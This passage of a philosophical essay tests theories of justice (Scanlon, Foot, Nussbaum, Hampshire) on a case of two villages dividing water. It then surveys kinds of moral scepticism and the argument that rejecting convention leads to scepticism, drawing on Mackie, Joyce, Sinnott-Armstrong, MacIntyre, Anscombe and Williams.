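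Scanlon's agreement must also be unforced. This rules out threats, and it also means that nobody may get better terms because he can hold out longer. If the small village controlled the well, it could refuse to share the water until the large village agreed to almost anything. Harman's theory lets this kind of power help to determine what morality requires, while Scanlon's excludes it.

Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually generous. Members of the small village might be willing to live on 3 litres each so that everybody in the large village could have 4.5. They could reasonably accept this, but they could also reasonably refuse, so a principle that demanded it would be open to objection.

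To decide whether someone can reasonably reject a principle, Scanlon compares that person's complaint with the complaints others would have under the alternatives. In the case of the 90 litres, the man who would die if he got no water has a much stronger complaint than anyone who would have to do without an extra tenth of a litre. Nothing is added up, so it makes no difference whether there are 29 of these other people or 29 million. That is an advantage in this case, but Scanlon admits that there may be other cases in which numbers should count, and he does not explain here how they would.

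If the villagers chose as Harsanyi suggested, without knowing who they would be, each would have a 1 in 30 chance of being the man without water. Somebody who cared very little about small risks might accept this to get more water. Scanlon replies that one self-interested person's willingness to take this gamble does not show that the man who loses has no reasonable objection to the principle.

The comparison is much closer for the other 30 litres. Compared with equal shares per village, equal shares per person give each member of the large village a quarter of a litre more and each member of the small village half a litre less. Members of the small village therefore have more to lose, but equal shares per person would not leave them worse off than anyone else, whereas equal shares per village would leave members of the large village worse off than members of the small one. On Scanlon's view,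 both the size of a loss and how badly off it leaves someone matter. If nobody has a special claim, equal shares per person look hardest to reject, because a member of the small village would have to explain why he should have more than other people.

The diggers can offer their work as an explanation. They could reasonably reject a principle that gave that work no weight, but it is less clear that they could insist on all 30 litres, particularly if some of the people involved were children who did not dig. Scanlon's test may therefore permit several divisions between these extremes.

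Critics can fairly say that this argument depends mostly on the word "reasonably". Scanlon accepts that his theory does not reduce the notion to anything simpler and says he is only trying to describe it clearly. The test still has some use, because it excludes bargaining power and requires people to consider each other's complaints one by one. But two villagers who disagree about what the diggers deserve are likely to disagree about what anyone could reasonably reject.

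### What human beings need

Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Martha Nussbaum start from facts about human life rather than from agreement. Anscombe argued that some things are necessary because people cannot have an important good without them. For example, people need to get one another to do things without using force, so they need something like promising. She is a conventionalist about the duties that promises create, even though the need for promises does not depend on convention.

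Foot, another English philosopher, compared moral goodness with the goodness of other living things. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. She thought a person who cannot be trusted is defective in a similar way, given how human beings live. Nussbaum, an American philosopher, lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health and control over one's environment. She holds that a just society must give each person a minimum level of each capability.

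The need for water clearly settles the 90 litres. A village could not remove this need by changing its rules, so it is a standard that does not rest on convention. Whether the need also settles the 30 depends on how much water a decent life takes. If people need 4 litres a day to stay healthy, only equal shares per person meet everyone's needs, because equal shares per village leave the large village's members with 3.75 each. If 3.5 litres are enough, equal shares per village are acceptable too. If 3 are enough, all the divisions meet the need.

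In the last case, the standard does not settle how to divide the extra water. Nussbaum does not claim to say what justice requires once everyone is above the threshold. A division that gave all 30 litres to one man would pass her test if nobody needed them, but it might still be unjust, because something other than need could count against it.

Water is also an unusually favourable example. According to a 1985 review in The New York Review of Books, Hampshire objected to Aristotle's comparison between discovering what is good for people and discovering what food is good for the body. Culture affects what people can see as a valuable life, but does not affect their digestion in the same way. His objection is a serious difficulty for detailed accounts of living well, such as one that makes family life or political activity essential for everyone, but much less of a difficulty for the claims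 that people need water and that torture is bad for them.

Hare also objected that philosophers who tie morality to some content by definition may win only an argument about words. People could respond that they do not believe in making "moral" judgments and go on asking how to live. In *is moral a dirty word*, Mary Midgley replies that these would be rather odd people if they meant they did not believe in judging effects on human happiness. She thinks they sound more like people who object to conventional judgments, or even to universal ones. This seems right, and it also counts against Hare, since somebody could equally refuse to make the universal judgments that he regards as moral. Whether any of these standards gives such a person a reason to act is a separate question.

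### Hearing the other side

All these standards concern what people should end up with, but *Justice Is Conflict* (Hampshire, 1996) proposes a standard for how they should decide. Hampshire thought that people would always disagree about what is good and therefore about what counts as a fair distribution. But almost every society has to settle disputes, choose policies and find out who was responsible for disasters. He argues that a procedure for doing these things is fair only if it follows the rule "hear the other side", and that a procedure that breaks this rule is unjust always and everywhere, whatever view of the good life people hold.

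Hampshire thinks this rule is independent of convention because people already follow it in their own thinking. Even someone who rejects every liberal value has to consider the arguments for and against an action to decide sensibly whether to take it. He suggests that people learn to do this by imitating public arguments, and he regards fairness in public and rationality in private as forms of the same thing.

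Hampshire's argument is not entirely convincing. A general planning an ambush may think carefully about what his enemies would do and what could be said against his plan. He is rational in Hampshire's sense, but he has not given his enemies a hearing, and it would be foolish to do so. To show that the general owes them a hearing, Hampshire would need to explain why their claims matter, as well as their likely behaviour. Hampshire's better argument may be that the alternative to fair procedures is often violence, which nearly everyone has reason to avoid.

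For the two villages, the rule means that each must be able to argue its case before they divide the water, so the stronger village cannot simply impose a division. But the rule does not determine what they should do after they have listened. If every person has one vote, the large village wins by 20 to 10 and could take all the extra water, while if every village has one vote, there is a tie. They could appoint an arbitrator, but they would have to agree on whom to appoint. Hampshire accepts that rules of this kind are local and a matter of history. His second condition for a just procedure is that an institution for settling disputes exists, and the villages do not have one yet.

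The rule does not settle how to divide the 90 litres either, since the large village could hear the small one out and then vote to let its members die. Hampshire says that people may override the procedure to save lives or prevent widespread misery, and he counts starvation, massacre and torture among the evils that hardly change from one culture to another. That exception would protect everybody's 3 litres, but because dying of thirst is an evil, not because both villages were heard. A society could also follow its procedures scrupulously among citizens while giving slaves no hearing. Hampshire can object that this does not treat the slaves as a side in the dispute, but he would then need a standard for deciding who counts as a side.

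### Where a local rule is necessary

The table brings together the results for the two villages.

| Standard | The 90 litres | The 30 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit, including Hare's version | Everyone gets 3 litres, if no other use of the water is worth more than a life | Depends on the effects; equal shares per person if each extra litre is worth less than the last |
| Kant's universal law | Everyone gets 3 litres | Permits several divisions, but the villages must adopt a common rule |
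| Reasonable rejection | Everyone gets 3 litres | Equal shares per person if nobody has a special claim; otherwise it may permit several divisions |
| Human need | Everyone gets 3 litres | Silent, unless people need more than 3 litres |
| Hearing each side | Silent, though Hampshire lets the saving of life override procedure | Limits how the villages decide, not what they decide |

A standard may settle how much each person should get without settling who must provide it. Suppose two villagers have 6 litres of water each and a third has none. Either could give him 3 litres, or each could give him 1.5. If each waits for the other to act, he will die, so they need some way of dividing the task, although they can know without any custom that he must not die.

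Scanlon explains best how a local rule can then bind people without being the basis of morality. He thinks that some important duties, such as helping others or looking after dependants, can be defined in many acceptable ways, and that a society has to establish one of them by convention. Once it has done so, breaking the rule is usually wrong, because people who need an acceptable rule could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone ignore it. If the villages settle on equal shares per person, a man who takes more at night acts wrongly even if another rule would have been just as good. But a rule that left the small village to die would not bind anyone, because the people there could reasonably reject it.

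In an earlier essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Hampshire gives convention a larger place. He returns to the Greek question of whether morality belongs to custom or to nature and answers that it belongs to both. Some moral claims must be defensible to anyone who sets aside his own interests. Hampshire then included broad principles of justice among these, but by 1996 he thought that only the fairness of procedures was constant. Other claims belong to a way of life, and their defenders do not expect everyone to agree. All societies need rules about matters such as sex, the family and the treatment of the dead, but the rules can differ. Hampshire compares them to the grammar of a language. Every language needs a grammar, and the rules of English still bind its speakers even though other languages have different rules.

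Hampshire takes these local rules more seriously than manners, because people feel shocked when someone breaks them, and the feeling can survive calm reflection. The Greeks and the Callatiae at Darius's court probably felt this way about each other's funerals. But the rules must be compatible with justice and must not cause avoidable unhappiness. Property falls between the two kinds of claim. Hampshire thinks it depends partly on local custom, but that people who have property rights must be able to defend them by argument if challenged. The diggers could not just say that keeping all the water was their way of life. The lecture *Liberal Humanism* finds a similar division in the work of the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that a morality might be what Spartans demand of other Spartans, but that something like justice is part of every morality.

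It is often unclear where the universal claims stop and the local ones begin. In the 1985 review, Dworkin agrees with Hampshire that justice leaves some details to each society, such as the exact form of a fair trial. But people disagree about how many. One villager may think that justice requires equal shares of the extra water, while another thinks that the villages may do as they like once everyone has enough to live on. Dworkin points out in The New York Review of Books that people who argue about how far justice leaves them free to follow their traditions are assuming that justice does not itself come from those traditions. They could be mistaken about that, but they cannot settle their disagreement merely by finding out what the traditions are.

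## Kinds of moral scepticism

People who argue about what justice requires usually assume that one of them could be right, that they could find out who is right, and that the answer would give them a reason to act. Moral sceptics doubt at least one of these assumptions, but few doubt all three, so a person who "ends in scepticism" could hold any of several views.

### What each kind of sceptic denies

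The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes the kinds of moral scepticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Skepticism* (2002). The judgment "torture for fun is wrong" is enough to show how they differ.

Noncognitivists think that moral judgments cannot be true or false. A. J. Ayer held that people who call an act wrong are only expressing disapproval, much as if they had named the act in a horrified voice. R. M. Hare thought moral judgments were prescriptions. A common objection is that people also use moral words when they are not expressing disapproval or prescribing anything. Someone who says "if torture is wrong, it is wrong to pay a torturer" has not condemned anyone, and someone who says that eating meat is not wrong may not care whether people eat it. Some later philosophers in this tradition, such as Simon Blackburn, try to show that people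 can still call moral judgments true. If they succeed, it is doubtful whether they are sceptics.

Error theorists think that moral judgments are attempts to state facts, but that no such facts exist. For them, "torture for fun is wrong" is untrue in roughly the way that "my dog is a unicorn" is. They also deny that torture, or anything else, is morally permissible, because that too would be a moral fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on moral anti-realism.

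Other sceptics question whether people have moral knowledge or grounds for their moral beliefs, rather than whether moral claims are true. They may deny that anybody knows that torture for fun is wrong, or even that anybody is justified in believing it. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that sceptics of this sort can still hold ordinary moral beliefs as firmly as anyone else. Pyrrhonian sceptics take no position on whether anyone has moral knowledge or justified moral beliefs. Sextus went further and suspended judgment on the moral claims themselves.

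Practical sceptics may agree that torture for fun is wrong and that everyone knows it. They doubt that everyone has a reason to refrain from it, or that everyone has enough reason to make doing it irrational.

| Kind of scepticism | View of "torture for fun is wrong" | What the sceptic can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivism | It cannot be true or false | Lifelong opposition to torture |
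| Error theory | It is an attempt to state a fact, but is not true | That many people have reasons of their own not to torture |
| Denial of moral knowledge | Nobody knows it | That it is true, and that people are justified in believing it |
| Denial of justified moral belief | Nobody is justified in believing it | That it is true |
| Suspension of judgment | No position on whether it is true, known or justified | Acting on how things seem, or on local custom |
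| Practical scepticism | Some people may lack a sufficient reason, or any reason, to act on it | That it is true and everyone knows it |

Some of these views imply others. On the traditional account, people know something only if it is true and they are justified in believing it. So if no moral judgment is true, or nobody is justified in believing one, nobody has moral knowledge. The reverse does not hold, because people may have good grounds to believe something true and still not know it. People may also have good grounds to believe something false, as early astronomers did when they thought the sun went round the earth. An error theorist could therefore accept that other people's moral beliefs are justified, though she could hardly say this of her own.

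Conventionalists need not be sceptics of any of these kinds. If a society's conventions make an act wrong, its members can usually find out that it is wrong, just as they can find out the price of a diamond. Conversely, someone could believe that moral facts do not depend on any convention and that nobody has grounds for any opinion about them.

The form of moral scepticism that best deserves to be called extreme holds that no moral judgment is true, nobody is justified in believing one, and nobody ever has any reason to do what morality is supposed to require. On this view, even a man who hates cruelty has no reason not to torture someone. None of the three denials goes this far on its own. Nobody can hold this view and also suspend judgment on the same claims, since denying something means taking a position on it.

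### Mackie's two arguments

J. L. Mackie introduced the term "error theory" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He gave two main arguments against objective values, one from moral disagreement and one from how strange such values would have to be.

The argument from disagreement starts from the variety of moral codes. Mackie thinks it is easier to explain this variety by people's different ways of life than by supposing that they all perceive objective values, most of them very badly. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* illustrates the point with monogamy. People in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because it is how they live, rather than having adopted it after discovering that it is good.

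This is a better argument than Benedict's, because Mackie does not claim that variety proves anything by itself, only that objective values are not the best explanation of it. But his explanation covers only matters on which societies differ, and perhaps everyone agrees that torturing babies for fun is wrong. An error theorist can reply that agreement is not good evidence of truth either, because shared beliefs can help people cooperate even if they are false. Sinnott-Armstrong's example is a belief that the neighbours will catch every thief, which would reduce theft even where thieves could easily get away with it.

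The argument from strangeness is more ambitious, because it would apply even if everyone agreed. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out the usual reading of it, which can be put as follows:

1. It is part of the meaning of "moral obligation" that moral obligations are objectively prescriptive, which on one interpretation means that they give people reasons to act whatever those people want.
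2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. Therefore, there are no moral obligations.

Richard Joyce, a later error theorist, compares moral obligation with the Polynesian notion of *tapu*. Dines (2023) explains in *Ethics Without Errors* that a thing is *tapu* if it carries a kind of pollution that spreads by contact and that people can remove by ritual, usually washing. Since nothing carries such pollution, nothing is *tapu*, even if people sincerely say that something is.

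Mackie's second premise threatens much of ordinary moral thinking. If the guard who refuses to torture a prisoner would still have a reason to refuse even if he did not care about the prisoner, then there is a demand on him that does not come from anything he wants. Mackie saw no place for such demands in a scientific picture of the world. Many philosophers reply that there is nothing strange about them, and that the prisoner's pain is simply a reason not to torture him. This reply is hard to prove, but so is Mackie's premise, since someone can recognise that a demand is unlike a physical object without concluding that it does not exist.

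Berker doubts that Mackie was an error theorist in the present sense. By his count, Mackie says forty-six times in the relevant chapter that there are no objective values, and fourteen times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie also spends the second part of his book defending his own theory of right and wrong. Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether he is wise and loving. Berker thinks the joke misses the point. On his reading, Mackie held that moral values exist but depend on human concerns, and that the only error is the common assumption that they are objective.

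The evidence for this reading is strong. The reading would make Mackie much less of a sceptic, because he could accept that torture for fun is wrong by standards that people have made. But most philosophers who call themselves error theorists today defend the more radical view, so it needs an answer whether or not Mackie held it.

### What morality claims beyond etiquette

Mackie's argument depends on what moral demands are supposed to be like. Kant called them categorical, meaning that they apply to people whatever their desires. Hypothetical demands apply only to people with a certain aim. If a woman no longer wants to go to New York, it is no longer true that she ought to buy a ticket there.

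Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* points out that the rules of etiquette also apply regardless of people's wishes. Under these rules, someone who receives an invitation in the third person should answer in the third person, even if they sensibly decide to ignore the rule. Foot also imagines a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning tomorrow and would be delighted to cause a scandal, but the secretary does not have to take back what he said, because the rule applies to the member whether he cares about it or not.

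Hardly anyone thinks that the member therefore has a reason to obey. So a rule can apply to a person regardless of his wishes without giving him a reason to follow it. Foot poses a dilemma for those who think moral rules always give reasons. If every "should" that applies regardless of a person's wishes gives him a reason, people can create reasons by making up silly rules. If not, philosophers have to explain why the moral "should" always does. They can't just insist that moral considerations are reasons, because a devotee of etiquette could say the same about table manners.

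Foot concludes that a man who cares only about himself may have no reason to be moral. In a related 1972 paper, she wrote that such a man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He still acts wrongly, so Foot was a practical sceptic but not a sceptic about moral truth. She also did not think that morality is conventional, as etiquette is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that she always took the content of morality to depend on facts about human life.

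Foot also denied that her view would make people worse. Kant thought that people who act on their desires are always seeking their own happiness. Foot replied that a man may simply want to help others. He may be honest because he cares about the people whom dishonesty harms and wants to live openly with his neighbours. Such a man needs no reason that is independent of what he wants. This describes many decent people convincingly, but it offers little to the victim of someone who tortures for fun, since on Foot's view the torturer might have no reason to stop.

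Joyce accepts the comparison with etiquette up to a point. He calls the demands of etiquette, and even the rules of gladiatorial combat, weak categorical imperatives, because they apply to people whatever they want, but only from the standpoint of the institution. He thinks moral demands are meant to be strong ones, which give everyone a genuine reason to comply. People who condemn torture would not accept that it is wrong only from the standpoint of those who care about morality. Joyce then argues that there are no such reasons, because a person's reasons depend on what a better-informed version of that person would want, and this depends on the person's current desires. If he is right on both points, "torture for fun is wrong" is not true.

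So Joyce shared Foot's earlier view that an indifferent torturer may have no reason to stop. They disagreed about whether people who call his act wrong are claiming that he has one. *The error in the error theory* (2008) sides with Foot. People can condemn the murderer Charles Manson by standards they care about, without supposing that those standards have any authority for him. They insist on morality more than on etiquette because it matters more to them. Even if everyone did assume that morality has authority over everybody, this would not make their moral judgments false, just as people who believed that water was an element were still right that there was water in the well.

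Joyce answers comparisons of this kind by asking what a way of talking is for. People talked about witches to pick out women with magical powers, so the word lost its use when they learned that nobody has such powers. They talked about motion to describe how things change place, and could go on doing so after giving up the idea of absolute motion. It is hard to decide which of these moral talk resembles. If its purpose is to state reasons that nobody can escape, Joyce is right. But people also use it to protect one another from harm and to decide whom to trust, and it could serve those purposes even if there were no inescapable reasons. David Lewis thought that the question might have no definite answer. Nothing would strictly count as a value, though something might come close enough to be called one in a looser sense.

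Foot changed her mind twice about whether everyone has a reason to be just. In 1959 she argued that everyone does, because the virtues benefit the people who have them, much as sound limbs do. By 1972 she had given this up, partly because justice can require too great a sacrifice. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she held that practical rationality includes recognising moral reasons, so someone who sees no reason to keep a promise is reasoning badly, whatever he wants. In one of her last essays, she asks how it can be rational to act justly when there are clear reasons not to and no further reason for being just. Her final view would give the torturer a reason to stop, but it depends on her account of what it is for a human being to live and reason well. Mackie and Joyce would say that this kind of account assumes the authority it is supposed to explain.

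### Which alternatives a believer must rule out

Sinnott-Armstrong's own scepticism concerns justification rather than truth or reasons. One argument he considers uses the hypothesis of moral nihilism, that nothing is morally wrong. Nihilists can add that people would believe in wrongness anyway, because such beliefs helped their ancestors to cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Nobody is justified in rejecting this hypothesis.
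2. If it is wrong to torture babies for fun, the hypothesis is false, and people are justified in believing that this follows.
3. Anyone who is justified in believing one thing, and in believing that another follows from it, is justified in believing the other.
4. Therefore, nobody is justified in believing that it is wrong to torture babies for fun.

We can't dismiss the first premise as absurd just because it is so obvious that torturing babies is wrong. The nihilist's hypothesis predicts that it would seem obvious, and an appeal to any moral belief assumes what the nihilist denies. Sextus's old problem about standards adds a difficulty. If every moral belief needs support from another, the chain of support must either go on for ever or return to its starting point.

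Sinnott-Armstrong responds by asking which alternatives a person has to rule out. A father at the zoo may have good grounds for thinking that an animal is a zebra and not a lion or a horse, but no grounds for ruling out a mule with painted stripes. So he is justified in believing that it is a zebra if the alternatives are lions and horses, but not if they include painted mules.

On this account, moral beliefs work in the same way. The "modest" set of alternatives contains the moral views that most people would take seriously in an ordinary discussion. A doctor on a hospital's ethics committee may be able to rule out all of these except her own. The "extreme" set also contains nihilism, which no one can rule out without begging the question. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that some moral beliefs are justified relative to the modest set, but none are justified relative to the extreme set. He suspends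 judgment on whether moral beliefs are justified without qualification, because he sees no way to decide which set is relevant.

This scepticism is also limited in that Sinnott-Armstrong can go on believing that torture is wrong. Cullity still finds it unstable in *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism*. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that it is better to make no claims about which beliefs are justified without qualification. But a nihilist could deny that anything is better than anything else, and nobody could refute this nihilist without begging the question either. By his own reasoning, Sinnott-Armstrong should suspend judgment about whether his advice is justified.

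He could answer that his advice is at least justified relative to the modest set. Cullity replies that being the best of a limited set may not count in an option's favour. One example is a set of three claims about how many breaths Julius Caesar took on the day he died: that he took an even number, exactly one, or some absurdly large number. The last two are plainly false, but that gives no one a reason to believe that the number was even, and the sensible response is to have no opinion. So it matters whether there is a good reason to consider only the options in the set.

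Cullity thinks that people deciding what to do can set aside the possibility that there are no reasons at all, even if they have not refuted it. A woman choosing between two actions is asking which she has more reason to do, and considering that possibility does not help her decide. Once she accepts that harm to herself is a reason against an action, she can ask why harm to other people should not be one too. If it seems to her that killing homeless people for fun is terrible, she can say what is so bad about it, she has checked her judgment for bias, and the people whose judgment she trusts agree, then Cullity thinks her belief is justified and the egoist has to explain why only his own interests count.

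This is a good answer to someone who merely points out that nihilism is possible. It is less effective against Joyce, who accepts that people have reasons and tries to explain why those reasons must depend on their desires. Cullity thinks such arguments are confused, but he has to defeat them before he can say that the egoist has no case. Also, his argument shows only that people who deliberate must treat some things as reasons, not that they are right to do so.

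### What error theorists advise

If an error theorist persuaded everyone that no moral judgment is true, people would still have to decide how to talk and how to bring up their children. They could not ask what they morally ought to do, but they could ask what would best serve the things they care about. Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, discusses four answers to that question.

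Abolitionists want people to stop making moral judgments. An abolitionist could still say that she hates torture and will help to prevent it, but not that it is wrong. Revisionists would keep moral words but change their meaning, perhaps so that "wrong" meant only that an act goes against standards the speaker supports. Fictionalists would have people go on saying that torture is wrong without believing it, as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Conservationists advise people to keep making moral judgments and believing them, even though those beliefs are false.

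Isserow prefers conservationism, arguing that the alternatives are hard to adopt or sustain and that all of them would lose some of the practical benefits of moral thinking. People who treated morality as a fiction might slip back into believing it, and make-believe is less effective than belief at helping people resist strong temptation. Conservationism is also difficult, because its followers would have to believe that nothing is wrong when they are in a philosophy seminar and that torture is wrong when they are elsewhere. Isserow believes that people can hold conflicting beliefs in different settings. That seems possible, but a person who remembers the seminar when tempted may use it as an excuse.

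Dines argues that the error theory is false. If it were true, there would be something illegitimate about looking at life from an ethical point of view, but Dines holds that this point of view is legitimate because people cannot do without it in practice. An error theorist will reply that people may be unable to do without a false belief. Dines's more cautious suggestion, that many of the arguments for error theory count against only part of morality, is easier to accept. A utilitarian, for example, might decide that all claims about moral rights are false and still believe that torture is wrong because of the suffering it causes.

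Conservationists would leave a society's accepted morality unchanged. Fictionalists would keep its rules and language, so parents could still scold a child for cruelty, though neither they nor the child would believe that cruelty was really wrong. Revisionists would give moral words new meanings, and the effect on the rules would depend largely on what those meanings were. A society might keep the rule against torture and drop others that nobody wanted to support. Abolitionists would give up accepted morality, but not every rule. They could keep laws against torture, drive on the agreed side of the road and queue for the bus, as long as nobody claimed that breaking these rules was morally wrong.

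## The argument that rejecting convention leads to scepticism

Joyce and Sinnott-Armstrong arrived at their kinds of scepticism by thinking about reasons and evidence, and neither needed to say much about convention. Defenders of the collapse argument think there is a quicker way to get there, which is simply to deny that morality rests on convention. In full, they argue:

1. If convention does not ground moral standards, any moral standards that bind people must hold independently of convention.
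2. A standard that binds people independently of convention must be both general and practical.
3. No standard is both, because any standard specific enough to guide action borrows its content from convention.
4. So, if convention does not ground moral standards, none of them binds anyone, or at least nobody can know that one does.

According to the collapse argument, a visitor who condemns a landowner for keeping slaves can say only two things. She can tell him that he ought to treat people justly, but he can agree, since he and his neighbours think he does. Or she can give him a detailed rule about who may own what and who must work for whom, but he can reply that she is quoting the customs of her own country.

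Few philosophers have put the argument in quite this way. Its best support comes from Alasdair MacIntyre, Elizabeth Anscombe and Bernard Williams, who each argued that modern morality has lost something that used to make sense of it, though none of them accepted the argument's conclusion.

### MacIntyre on morality without a tradition

In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish philosopher MacIntyre recalls that Captain Cook's sailors were surprised to learn that Polynesian men and women were forbidden to eat together. When the sailors asked why, the Polynesians said it was *taboo*, but could say little about what that meant. MacIntyre suggests that they had kept the rules after losing the beliefs that once explained them. About forty years later, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii, and MacIntyre was struck by how easily he did it.

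MacIntyre thinks modern moral rules are in a similar condition. In the tradition he traces back to Aristotle, moral rules helped people move from their untrained nature to what they could be if they fulfilled their purpose as human beings. Modern philosophers kept many of the rules but gave up the idea that humans have such a purpose. McPherson (2017), in *Traditional Morality and Sacred Values*, explains that MacIntyre's phrase "the Enlightenment project" refers to their attempt to justify morality without that idea. Hume tried to base morality on feeling, Kant on reason and Søren Kierkegaard on choice, and MacIntyre thinks each had good objections to the others.

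He also thinks all such attempts were bound to fail. If the rules were meant to change what people naturally want, it would be surprising if anyone could derive them from those same wants. When a farmer's crops and animals win prizes, we can conclude that he is a good farmer, because farming has a purpose. If human life has no purpose, no similar facts can show that someone is a good human being.

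This explains fairly well why it is hard to justify a rule such as chastity from scratch. It is less convincing for the rule against torture, since a prisoner does not need a theory of human purpose to have a complaint about the pain. A tradition, in MacIntyre's sense, is also more than a set of conventions. Its members argue about what it requires, and he later held that when a tradition falls into crisis, they may come to see that a rival tradition can explain and resolve the crisis. They would then have reason to change their minds by their own standards, so the change would hardly amount to scepticism.

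Alldritt (2023), in *Fundamental Disagreement and Ethical Self-Consciousness*, reads MacIntyre as holding that universal moral claims extend only as far as the institutions that support them. This could mean either that people without those institutions will not understand the claims or that the claims do not apply to them. The landowner is excused only on the second reading.

### Anscombe on obligation without a lawgiver

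MacIntyre acknowledged a debt to Anscombe, whose *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) argued that the idea of moral obligation is left over from belief in a divine lawgiver, which most modern philosophers have given up. Jews, Stoics and Christians thought that God's law required people to be virtuous, so to act wrongly was to break that law. Philosophers who no longer believe in such a lawgiver still say that people are morally obliged to do things, and this still feels like a verdict. Anscombe compares them to people who go on calling acts "criminal" after criminal law and the courts have been abolished and forgotten.

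Anscombe considers several replacements for God as lawgiver. She is unimpressed by the norms of a society, because such norms can be bad. She calls Kant's idea of legislating for oneself absurd, because one might as well call every decision a person makes a vote won by one to nil. Someone who looked for laws in nature might conclude, much as Callicles did, that he should eat the weaker. A contract binds only people who know they have made one. Finally, the virtues might be a norm for human beings in the way that a full set of teeth is, even though many people lack some teeth. Anscombe does not object to this idea, but she points out that a norm of this kind is not a law.

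So Anscombe rejects convention as the source of moral law and finds nothing except God to replace it, which is close to what the collapse argument predicts. But she does not conclude that every act is acceptable. She recommends that philosophers stop asking whether an act is "morally wrong" and ask instead whether it is unjust, untruthful or unchaste, and she thinks the answer will sometimes be obvious. Aristotle had no word for "morally wrong", and he was not a sceptic. The visitor can therefore still call the landowner unjust. Anscombe admits that philosophers cannot yet explain why an unjust man is a bad man, and thinks they need a better account of action and virtue first.

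One can also doubt whether "obligation" became empty when people stopped believing in a lawgiver. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after learning that atoms can be split. Anscombe would reply that physicists can say what they now mean by "atom", and that a philosopher who wants to keep "moral obligation" should do the same. Scanlon attempts this without mentioning a lawgiver, through his test of what nobody could reasonably reject.

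### Williams on reflection and ethical knowledge

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, gives the best reason to think that no standard can be both general and practical. He starts from "thick" ethical concepts, such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude. Whether a man is a coward depends on the facts, and calling him one usually gives people a reason to act, for example by not relying on him. "Right" and "good" are more general, but their use does not depend on the facts in the same way.

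Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same thick concepts and never reflect on them. They might have a word for a kind of disrespect that only a younger brother can show. If they apply it carefully and correct their mistakes, Williams thinks they can know that a particular boy has behaved in this way. A visiting anthropologist can agree that what they say is true without being willing to say it himself. Williams compares him to an outsider who knows that the pupils of a school call one of its buildings "Weeds". Only pupils may use the name, but the outsider can still agree that a pupil who said "Robertson is at Weeds" spoke the truth.

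Now suppose the society meets other peoples, and its members begin to wonder whether this is a good way to judge younger brothers. They may find they can no longer use the word, and so can no longer form beliefs of that kind, though their old beliefs have not become false. They will probably talk instead about what is right in general, but Williams sees no hope that people will come to agree on that by discovering the truth. He concludes that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

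Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, partly defends this claim, which he had earlier opposed. He points out that it is in some ways ordinary for thinking to destroy knowledge. A juggler who thinks about how he juggles may no longer know how to go on, and a flustered student may lose a correct answer by wondering why she is about to write it down. Williams's cases are unusual because people cannot get the knowledge back while they keep reflecting, since they no longer share the outlook that gave the concept its point.

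Williams says that some ethical knowledge survives reflection, and that there was more of it in less reflective times. The concept of brutality has survived a good deal of reflection, and the visitor can use it to describe how the landowner treats his slaves. The reflective society may also have gained something. If its members gave up their word because they saw that it kept younger brothers in their place, they seem to have learned that this was unfair. Williams would call this a gain in understanding, not the discovery of a moral truth, because he doubts that such truths could explain why people come to agree on them. Someone who thinks that moral truths need not explain people's agreement can say that the society has replaced one piece of moral knowledge with another.

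### Rejecting the foundation and keeping the rules

A person can deny that convention is the ultimate basis of morality and still believe that many conventional rules are morally binding, provided that something other than convention explains why. Someone who overlooks this may easily conclude that, if convention is not the basis of morality, conventional rules have no moral force.

Anscombe's example of buying potatoes shows how this can work. If she orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends her a bill, then in normal circumstances she owes him money. Nobody could owe money without institutions such as currency and trade, and Anscombe likewise says that what counts as theft is relative to "whatever property institutions exist". But she counts both theft and refusing to pay as kinds of injustice. The standard that condemns injustice can be general, even though people apply it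 to facts that include local rules. Similarly, a doctor who follows the rule that the dose should suit the patient's weight has to weigh the patient, but does not derive the rule from that measurement.

A conventionalist may correctly object that scales only measure a weight, whereas the rules of trade create the debt. This difference is why Nieswandt and Scanlon disagree about how to explain such duties. But both can say that Anscombe must pay, so the objection does not support the collapse argument. The premise that binding standards must hold independently of convention is plausible for the basic standards, but false if applied to every binding standard.

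### Whether the demand for practical standards is too strong

If a standard had to settle every case to count as practical, conventions would fail too, since a society's rules can be vague or can conflict, as they did for Antiphon's witness. The American political scientist James Fishkin found a similar all-or-nothing demand in his interviews about moral reasoning.

Anscombe points out that positive instructions such as "Honour your parents" hardly ever prescribe a particular action. She says that a casuist, someone who applies moral principles to difficult cases, mainly asks whether a certain act would be permissible. A prohibition can guide people by ruling something out even if it leaves them many other things to do, as when a guard refuses to torture his prisoner but doesn't know what he should do instead.

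A practical standard must also give the agent a reason to act, and this demand is ambiguous. According to Moore, Williams thought that people have reason to do only what connects with something they already care about. If he was right, no standard gives everyone a reason, and that includes conventions, as Hume's knave shows. Williams said people should drop the requirement, which he traced to Socrates, that an ethics based on human nature must give each person a reason to live ethically. He did not conclude that they should give up on such an ethics, since it would be enough to show what sort of ethical life suits human beings in general.

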